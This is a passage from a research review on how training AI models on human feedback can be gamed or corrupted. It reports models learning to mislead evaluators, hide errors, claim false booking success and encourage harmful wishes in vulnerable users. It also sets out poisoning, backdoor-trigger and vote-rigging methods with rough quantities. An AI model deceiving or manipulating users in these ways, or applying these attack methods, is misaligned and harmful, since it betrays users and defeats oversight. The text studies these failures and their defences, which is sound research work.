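| Skip the installation | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The wary judge teaches the model to produce the long log, wasting effort on proving that it did the work (overjustification), while the trusting judge teaches it to skip the work. The quiet installation is the best action, but no level of trust teaches the model to choose it, because skipping the work also produces no output and carries no risk of a visible error.

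Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures cover every case in which RLHF prefers a worse policy, provided that what the judge sees is fully determined by what happened and that comparisons are unlimited. Let J be a policy's real average value and J_obs its average value in the judge's eyes. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. Then

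J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs − J is larger. Since this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, it can grow only if E⁺ rises, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ falls, which is overjustification.

The gap would disappear if the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaves, since a judge who knew that the model always hid its errors would give less weight to not seeing any. A more practical remedy is to build the judge's likely beliefs into the training algorithm. This led to the best policy in three of four small tests where the ordinary method failed. It cannot work in general, because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the model had suppressed errors, so the labels cannot show which behavior the judge would prefer. It also requires developers to know what raters believe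 about things the raters cannot see.

### Judges whom the model can change

The judge in these examples may be wrong about the facts but always wants the same things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose wants can change. It writes the reward at step t as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current beliefs, preferences and emotions, and lets the model's actions change θ.

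In the paper's simplest example, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards, but it changes him so that he would score the next one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's standards at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to convert him.

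RLHF for language models can produce the incentive even faster. People usually rate a response after reading it, when it has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to letting Bob, in his final state, judge everything that came before. Influence can then raise the reward in a single step, so keeping conversations short does not protect against it.

Planning over shorter periods doesn't always help either. Clickbait attracts a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, though it might not if it looked further ahead. Bob's case is the opposite, because the gain comes later.

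Another approach is to choose more carefully whose judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each. Five of the eight objectives are shown here.

| Whose judgement sets the reward | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to turn them into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Their earlier objections no longer count |
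| The person at the start | The model may hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the model | The model cannot help them improve on that path, and some bad influence remains possible |
| Every version of the person, all of whom must find the model at least as good as doing nothing | Often the only option left is to do nothing |

The last two rows matter because some influence is welcome. People use tutors and therapists partly to change how they think. Carroll and colleagues point out that, with a different story, the numbers in Bob's example could describe a change that most people would approve of. Researchers can use mathematics to identify an incentive to influence someone, but deciding whether the influence is legitimate requires a moral judgement.

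### The experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch when nobody is trying to train a misleading model. Their study provided the first systematic evidence from human participants.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In question answering, a model chose between two answers about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote Python code to solve a problem. The models were small, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, and were trained first on examples and then with PPO. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming,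 the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

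| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. On questions with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgments became less accurate than chance. They had kept up their effort, still using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds on average, against 540 before RLHF).

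The evaluators' comments suggest how they were misled. Before RLHF, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers at once. Afterwards, it invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one side. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests.

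As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading behavior.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this experiment reveals about ordinary RLHF. They had meant to build on it, but noticed that their copy of the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, to about 98% of the questions. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model, and the reward models received no story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

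A model in this position cannot learn to be right more often, and its reward model couldn't recognise a right answer anyway, so it can only learn to argue more convincingly. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward after making three changes. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy stagnated or fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the other two changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

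Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that developers often shorten inputs when computing power is limited. They also said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. The argument about raters has some force, since people giving feedback often see only part of what they need to judge an answer. But the original article did not describe these limits, and many readers thought the experiment tested normal training.

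The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the study with people. They found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

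The human measurements are still valid. They are good evidence that a model trained by a judge who lacks the facts gets better at convincing people who have the facts but little time. They are only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model can find the truth, and in the one version that anyone has rerun with the full story, training favoured the truth.

### Training on simulated users

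A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which could let a model treat different people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines this risk.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, whose ratings also came from a language model. The researchers treated the best- and worst-rated conversations as thumbs up and thumbs down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process. They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected problems.

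| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user's pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

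The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same pattern appeared in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that a model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice and only a minority rewarded harmful support. The minority's backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also learned to do this when their backgrounds differed from other users' in other ways, without indicating that they were gullible.

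The majority's feedback doesn't protect such a small group, because the optimal RLHF solution treats each prompt separately. If a prompt shows that the user belongs to the 2%, the preferences of the other 98% have no effect on the optimal response. The group's size matters mainly because a smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

Average scores also hide the problem. If a model harms 90% of a group that makes up 2% of users, and harms nobody else, a test across all users finds harm in 1.8% of conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in models trained entirely on gameable users, and they showed none in the model trained with 2% gameable users.

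To try to prevent the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model was safer.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Even where the filter caught most harmful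 conversations, the model could learn from borderline ones that got through.

When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to manipulate them. This suggests intent but doesn't prove it, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent, and their main results don't depend on one.

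### How far the simulations can be trusted

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In most of the settings, the same Llama model that the researchers were training also played the users, so it may have learned to exploit a language model's weaknesses instead of a person's. Williams and colleagues answer that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, and that training a chatbot to encourage real people's drug use would be unethical. They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues, but the failed replication has since weakened that support.

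The researchers also chose the settings to show the effect, and they call the one about harmful advice unrealistic. The experiments can show that feedback gaming is possible and that certain defences fail against it, but not how often it happens. They also leave more elaborate forms of influence untested. When Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, so the slow conversion in Bob's example remains a theoretical result.

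The models are old, and it is unclear whether newer ones would exploit people more or less. A more capable model has more ways to earn approval honestly, as the rerun with Llama 3.1 suggests, but it could also be better at recognising vulnerable people and finding tactics that a filter misses. Better evidence would come from systems that learn from real users.

### Evidence from deployed chatbots

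*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Meta. The company trained a version of its Meta AI chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, heart symbols that users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

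They gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested the three resulting models on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The middle setting raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the highest by 28%. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In tests before release, the average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the middle setting and 16% at the highest.

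The models had also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The word appeared in 0.72% of the original model's responses, and in 2.0% and 2.8% of responses from the two models trained on hearts. The more strongly trained one sometimes said it repeatedly. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

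This is clear evidence from real users that training exploits whatever goes along with approval. It is a mild case of feedback gaming, because a premature goodbye is annoying but doesn't deceive anyone. Han and colleagues did not test for targeted manipulation, but they found that the reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses and sometimes penalised proper refusals, so they relied on the other rewards to keep the model safe.

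Some developers think direct user feedback makes this kind of problem less likely. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, argues that users' own signals reflect their real preferences and so are harder to exploit than a reward model's predictions. In its tests, training on those signals increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. Removing the reward model prevents the system from exploiting that model's mistaken predictions. But it doesn't address the difference between what people watch and what they would endorse on reflection, which watch time cannot measure.

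In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort a person's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

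In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs up more often than the baseline. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. Any thumbs up they gave before they regretted it would count in the model's favour.

These findings are observational, so they cannot establish that training on approval caused the behaviour. People who want to hand over a decision may simply like a chatbot that makes it for them. But the findings do show that real users sometimes reward the kind of response that feedback gaming would produce. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes preferred the more disempowering response, so a developer who replaced users' clicks with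 that model's scores would still reward some disempowering responses.

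## How outsiders and models can corrupt human feedback

A model can game its feedback even when the people giving it are honest. People can also corrupt feedback by lying, and the damage depends on how much of the training data they control. A rater can write prompts and choose labels, a dataset supplier can add whole examples, and an ordinary user can only ask questions and vote on the answers. The model being trained can also skew the data without anyone lying, because it writes the responses that people compare.

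### A malicious rater

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a rater who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret word. The rater writes harmful requests that include the trigger and labels the more harmful of two responses as the better one. If the attack works, anyone who knows the trigger can add it to a request and get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. The model behaves normally for everyone else, which makes the backdoor hard to find.

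For the attack to work, the reward model must learn to score harmful responses higher when the trigger is present, and the language model must then learn to write them. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack with versions of Llama 2 and a public set of about 42,500 comparisons. They added the trigger to some prompts and swapped their preferred and rejected responses.

Corrupting the reward model took few labels. Before the attack, the smaller of two reward models scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, cut this to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger it was 74.5%, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

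Changing the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data, roughly 5% of the comparisons. Only 3% was enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one topic, or if reinforcement learning went through the data twice. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF withstands a little poisoned data because it already has to withstand noise from honest raters, who often disagree. When the attack succeeded, the trigger also worked on topics that had not appeared in training.

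The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. Nobody checked the labels, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the responses, and the developer reused the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning. But the researchers were limited to an existing dataset, and a real rater who could adapt prompts to the model might need fewer labels.

### A supplier of preference data

Preference labels are expensive, so some developers use public datasets, to which an attacker may be able to add examples. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack meant to make a model praise or criticise a particular target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, without needing a trigger. The researchers had a language model write responses that mentioned the target but closely resembled good ones from the dataset, then labelled these as preferred. The added pairs equalled 1–5%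 of the original data.

The poisoned reward models were as accurate as before on ordinary comparisons, but on average they scored the planted kind of response above the one people had originally preferred in 80 to 95% of pairs. The researchers then trained a language model for three rounds on responses chosen by best-of-N. They counted an attack as successful if the share of responses with the intended mention kept rising and reached at least 10%.

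By this measure, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attacks meant to produce praise, the model mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of its responses, even when the question was unrelated to the target. A developer would notice that immediately, so a real attacker would have to aim for a smaller effect.

Besides corrupting the labels, this attack added the planted responses to the examples that the model learned to imitate before preference training. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the model's responses, it rarely chose one that mentioned the target unless most of them did. They estimate that poisoning the labels alone would probably work only if the model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its responses.

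### Poisoning more than one stage

Developers have long since replaced the models in both experiments, but more recent work helps explain the results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the example responses, the preference labels or both, when training models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Like Rando and Tramèr, they aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The table shows how often it did so after preference training with DPO or PPO.

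| What the attacker poisoned | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Example responses only | Almost never | Almost never |
| Preference labels only | 93% with 1.5% of labels, 100% with 2% | Almost never, even with 5% of labels |
| Both | 100% with 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of labels | Often in the larger models, never in the smallest |

Under PPO, the two kinds of poison work only in combination. This may be because, in the ideal RLHF solution, a response's probability depends on both its original probability and its reward. Suppose that a model complies with a harmful request 0.01% of the time, and poisoned labels give compliance a reward advantage of 4. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of compliance by e^4, or about 55, which raises the compliance rate to only 0.5%. If poisoned examples have first raised the rate to 10%, the same reward advantage raises it to 86%.

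DPO was easier to poison than PPO, probably because it trains the model directly on the attacker's preference pairs. With PPO, the model learns only from responses it samples itself, which may never include the harmful one.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that developers who test each stage separately will underestimate the danger. But their strongest results come from one attacker using the same trigger in both stages. When two simulated attackers used different triggers, the trigger in the example responses had no measurable effect after PPO, and the one in the labels had almost none. Several unconnected attackers are therefore less dangerous than one who can reach both datasets. A round of DPO on clean data between the two poisoned stages largely suppressed the backdoor.

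The study measured poison as a share of each dataset, and the datasets differ in size, so its comparisons of how best to divide an attacker's budget are only approximate. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that flipping a preference label affects the final model less directly than changing a numerical reward would, which makes the result harder for an attacker to predict. Where a developer scores answers with a fixed rule, as in mathematics or programming, there are no preference labels to poison.

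### An ordinary user

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has much less control, because a user can vote on responses but cannot write them, and the model rarely produces the specific falsehood the attacker wants. Hillel and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that led the model to give a true statement about half the time and a false one otherwise. The simulated attacker then upvoted the false answers and downvoted the true ones.

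The even split matters because the attacker has nothing to reward if the model never gives the false answer, and approval can change little if the model always gives it. The researchers found that GPT-5, a much stronger model than the ones they trained, could also be led to vary its answers this way, giving the false one 43% of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on the votes, so this shows only that the first step of the attack works on a stronger model.

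Votes on such an artificial prompt can affect ordinary conversations because the model uses the same weights for both. Training that makes a false statement about an animal more likely in one context also tends to make it more likely when someone asks about the animal. The attack worked better when the artificial prompt also contained that question.

In most of the experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings using KTO. The attacker supplied 10% of the ratings, and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. They first let the attacker write the training examples directly, to find the upper limit of what preference training could teach. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions.

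The effect was weaker when the attacker had only user access. The rate at which the model chose false statements about invented creatures rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the artificial prompt included the plain question. The test offered two answers, so 51% is about what random guessing would produce. At that rate, the attack had removed the model's tendency to choose the true answer but had not made it consistently choose the false one. For false financial news, the rate reached 81%, but it was already 34% before the attack.

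Attempts to plant false facts mostly failed when the model was tested with open questions, which are a better guide to what users would see. Even in a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the model gave the false statement only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With the usual 200 poisoned ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. It could already write the code both safely and unsafely, so the ratings only had to make the unsafe version more likely.

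The training method also makes a large difference. Hillel and colleagues describe their results with DPO as comparable to those with KTO, but the DPO effect they report is much smaller, at only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. It is unclear how much effect a vote could have under other methods.

The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed throughout the attack, so that test would not have revealed it. But the experiments used small models and trained on unfiltered votes. Commercial developers may filter votes and usually combine them with other rewards, and the researchers could not test those safeguards.

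### The number or the share of bad examples

Having millions of users protects a service from this attack only if the attacker needs a certain share of the data. Nobody is likely to supply 10% of the ratings on a service that large, but if a fixed number of bad examples is enough, a larger dataset offers no protection.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pre-training. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

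The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on example responses. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. But they did not study preference labels or test whether the backdoors from pre-training would survive realistic post-training.

The closest evidence on feedback comes from Hillel and colleagues. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other matters and do not counteract them.

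Suppose a developer collects a million ratings, of which 100 concern a small company, and an attacker adds 300 more about that company. The attacker has supplied only 0.03% of all the ratings but 75% of those about the company. On a subject that 100,000 people had rated, the same 300 ratings would have little effect. If an attacker's influence depends on their share of the ratings on a subject, obscure subjects are the most exposed, and users are also least likely to notice errors about them.

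Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, that the share matters more. They found that training twice on data with 3% poison had a weaker effect than training once with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. But the 3% run repeated about 1,300 poisoned comparisons, while the 5% run contained about 2,100 different ones, so the number of different examples could explain the result. None of these studies varied the number and the share separately in a full pipeline with a reward model and PPO, so the question remains open for standard RLHF.

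### The model under training

Hahm and colleagues call it alignment tampering when a model's own responses skew the preference data, so that training strengthens an unwanted trait. This can happen even if the raters are honest and the model is unaware of it. Unlike in feedback gaming, the raters may judge quality correctly, but their labels don't record why they preferred an answer.

Suppose that every good answer from a model mentions "AI", no poor answer does, and raters choose the good answer 88% of the time. A reward model fits these choices best when it scores good answers 2 points above poor ones. It can do this by giving 2 points for quality and none for the keyword, none for quality and 2 for the keyword, or 1 point for each. All three fit equally well, and more labels of the same kind would not show which is right. Raters would need to see good answers without the keyword or poor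 answers with it, and this model never writes them.

The researchers deliberately trained such a link into Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the model tended to write either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. In the pairs that GPT-4.1 labelled in place of human raters, only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41% of cases, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. In a survey of people, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

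When two responses differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its labels gave the higher score to the response with the keyword in 77% of such pairs. The labels were reasonable, but the reward model became biased because the set of responses was skewed.

Further training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues also found increases under best-of-N sampling for nine other traits they had built in the same way, including promotion of Nike, claims that one sex is superior and self-preservation.

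When they trained a model whose answers were equally good with and without the keyword, use of the keyword did not increase. When quality differed only slightly, best-of-16 raised keyword use from 11% to 33%. The effect therefore depends on a link between the trait and quality, but the link can be weak.

The researchers also tried four independent reward models in place of the biased one. These gave lower scores to answers containing the keyword than to otherwise similar answers without it. Best-of-N still increased the model's use of the keyword, because the better answers still contained it.

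The skewed labels could also affect models without the built-in link, though less strongly. When the researchers trained two such models on them, use of the keyword rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. One model's peculiarities can therefore spread to other developers' models through public preference datasets that contain its responses.

Nobody knows how often such links arise in ordinary training. In a mild natural parallel, the chatbot in Meta's experiment with heart reactions said goodbye more often because farewells tended to accompany approval. An attacker who controls the earlier fine-tuning could also create a link on purpose, and would then not need to corrupt any labels.

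### Votes on public rankings

False votes can similarly corrupt public rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. A high rank attracts customers and publicity, so developers and their supporters have a motive to cheat. False votes could also enter training data, since researchers use preferences from the site to train reward models.

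An attacker can vote like any other visitor but must first work out which model wrote which answer. Hiding the models' names offers little protection because models have recognisable styles. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a detector that identified the answers of three leading models with at least 89% accuracy in their main tests.

The simplest way to rig a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena is to vote for the model whenever it appears. This is slow because the site has over 190 models, and a given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, note that gaining one place this way can take more than 10,000 votes. They found a faster method that uses every comparison, including those without the favoured model.

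Rigged votes can change a model's rank even in matchups that don't include it, because the ranking formula estimates all the scores together. Suppose an attacker wants a model to overtake a rival whose high score rests partly on its wins over a third model. If the attacker votes against the third model whenever it is matched with any model other than the rival, the third model's score falls. The rival's wins over it then count for less, so the rival's score falls too. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, Min and colleagues could improve a model's rank with hundreds of rigged votes. One model rose by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by one.

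The top of a ranking can be even more fragile. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) looked for the smallest changes that would put a different model in first place. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, reversing 3 carefully chosen votes did so. An outside voter cannot reverse other people's votes, but adding 9 new votes had the same effect.

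Such small numbers mean that the leading models were nearly tied, so part of the problem is treating a tiny difference as a real one. Giving the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models a statistically clear lead took about 13 times as many changes, on average across the datasets. Some rankings were much sturdier. In one based on nearly 30,000 votes about images, no set of added votes up to 5% of the total changed the leader.

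*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if 10% of votes are of poor quality, whether from indifference or malice, a model can move by up to five places in the rankings.

### Defences and their cost to honest minorities

Developers often check raters by including some comparisons whose right answers they already know, and dropping raters who get too many wrong. Someone who clicks at random has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten such checks, but a rater who lies only when a prompt contains a secret trigger will pass them all.

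These checks can also exclude honest people if the "right" answer is a matter of taste. A rater who sincerely disagrees with the developer on one comparison in five has only an 11% chance of matching all ten expected answers. The checks should therefore cover only questions with factual answers. As another safeguard, Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the responses. An attacker working alone could then plant a trigger or falsify a label, but could rarely do both for the same example.

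Robust aggregation combines labels in a way that limits the influence of a few unusual ones. The simplest version takes the majority choice of several raters. The table shows how often a minority of the rater pool would win the vote if a developer assigned five raters at random to each comparison and everyone outside the minority chose the other response.

| Minority's share of raters | Comparisons it wins with one rater | Comparisons it wins with five raters |
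|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% |

Having five raters label each item and taking the majority vote nearly eliminates the influence of a dishonest 5%, at five times the labelling cost. But it also suppresses sincere minorities. If 20% of raters want more detailed answers, or come from a region where a phrase is offensive, their view decides only 6% of the labels. Keeping separate records for different groups would preserve such disagreements, but it would also give a coordinated group of attackers more influence.

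Majority voting is harder to apply to user feedback because usually only one person sees each response. A developer could ask raters to review the responses that users approved, but the raters may not know what the users needed.

Limiting the number of votes per account makes an attack harder. If a developer counted at most ten ratings from each account, an attacker who wanted to submit 200 would need 20 accounts. The limit should be a fixed number, because a limit set as a share of all ratings would grow with the service, while the number of ratings an attacker needs might not. But a fixed limit would discard much of the feedback from the most frequent users. Limits based on internet addresses penalise people who share a connection, for example at a university. On Chatbot Arena, daily limits of this kind would obstruct an attack that needs 10,000 votes far more than one that needs a few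 hundred.

Anomaly detection looks for suspicious patterns, such as an account that always votes for the same model. It has trouble with poisoned data that closely resembles ordinary data, and Baumgärtner and colleagues consider their planted pairs hard to detect for this reason. It also flags honest accounts. If 1% of accounts were malicious, and a detector flagged 90% of those and 5% of honest accounts, only about 15% of the flagged accounts would be malicious. The other 85% would often belong to people with unusual tastes or needs, so deleting their votes would make the feedback less representative. Having staff review the flagged accounts would do less harm but cost more.

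Some measures avoid this conflict because they do not judge the people who vote. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting the example responses and the preference labels from different sources, so that one supplier cannot poison both. Developers can also test both the finished model and each stage. To catch planted facts, they could ask the model the same factual questions before and after each round of training on votes, and investigate any answer that changed without a good reason. This works only for facts they think to ask about.

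Alignment tampering needs other remedies because the raters are honest. Hahm and colleagues tested three kinds of reward model designed to resist misleading patterns. Under PPO, with two of them, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of responses, but the trained models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With the third, the trained model won over 90% of comparisons but used the keyword in every response. Collecting new labels after each round of training suppressed the keyword by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly.

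The researchers also built a detector that checks whether a model's responses to a prompt fall into two distinct groups with different rewards. Its false positive rate was 56%, too high for practical use. Finding a trait is much easier when a developer already suspects it, because raters can then compare equally good answers with and without it. Those comparisons provide evidence that ordinary labels lack.

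## How susceptible people are to influence designed by machines

Training a model on people's approval can make it more convincing even when nobody wants that. A campaign, a company or a government can also build or instruct a model to change people's minds. How well this works depends heavily on the setting. Researchers have steered people strongly in simple games and shopping tasks, moderately in political conversations, and hardly at all through remarks inserted into everyday chats.

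### Persuasion, manipulation and susceptibility

Persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning instead of informing it. A doctor who explains a test result persuades without manipulating, because the explanation gives the patient a better reason for their decision. Susceptibility is a tendency to respond to an influence for reasons unrelated to the merits of what is said.

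*An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) lists weaknesses of perception, attention, memory and reasoning that attackers can use. People tend to obey authority, for example, so an attacker may pose as a system administrator. Obeying a real administrator is usually sensible, but a false one can be just as effective. Susceptibility also varies with circumstances. Huang and Zhu cite evidence that people fall for fraudulent emails more easily when such emails are rare. Their list does not measure how much influence each weakness gives an attacker.

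One way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion is to ask whether people would respond differently if the merits of the case changed, though some examples remain hard to classify.

Suppose a true message warns about a drug's side effect and includes a photograph of a patient who suffered it. If readers are equally alarmed whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million, the message works through fear and can be manipulative even though it is accurate. If their fear rises and falls with the risk, the same photograph may help them understand what the risk means.

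A tutor might tell a struggling pupil that they have a gift for mathematics to keep them practising. If the praise is false, it exploits the pupil's wish to believe it, even if the pupil benefits and is later grateful. The good aim may justify the false praise, but it is still manipulation. Flattery can also affect how people judge a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies made people surer that they were right.

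An advertiser can tailor an advertisement to a reader's needs or weaknesses. A furniture shop that infers that a reader has back pain can show them an advertisement for a chair with good support, which gives them a relevant reason to buy. If the shop infers that the reader buys impulsively when tired and shows the same advertisement at two in the morning, it exploits a weak moment. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the text alone.

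Most experiments measure how much people's views or behavior changed, which is weak evidence of whether they had good reason to change. The results are therefore evidence about persuasion, and they are evidence about manipulation only if the experiment was designed to distinguish the two.

### Searching a model of human choice

Behavioural data become a tool of influence in three stages. Someone records what people choose in many situations, fits a model that predicts those choices, and then searches for inputs that lead the model to make a particular choice. The search uses the model instead of real people because it takes far more trials than they could complete. RLHF has a similar structure, with the reward model standing in for the raters.

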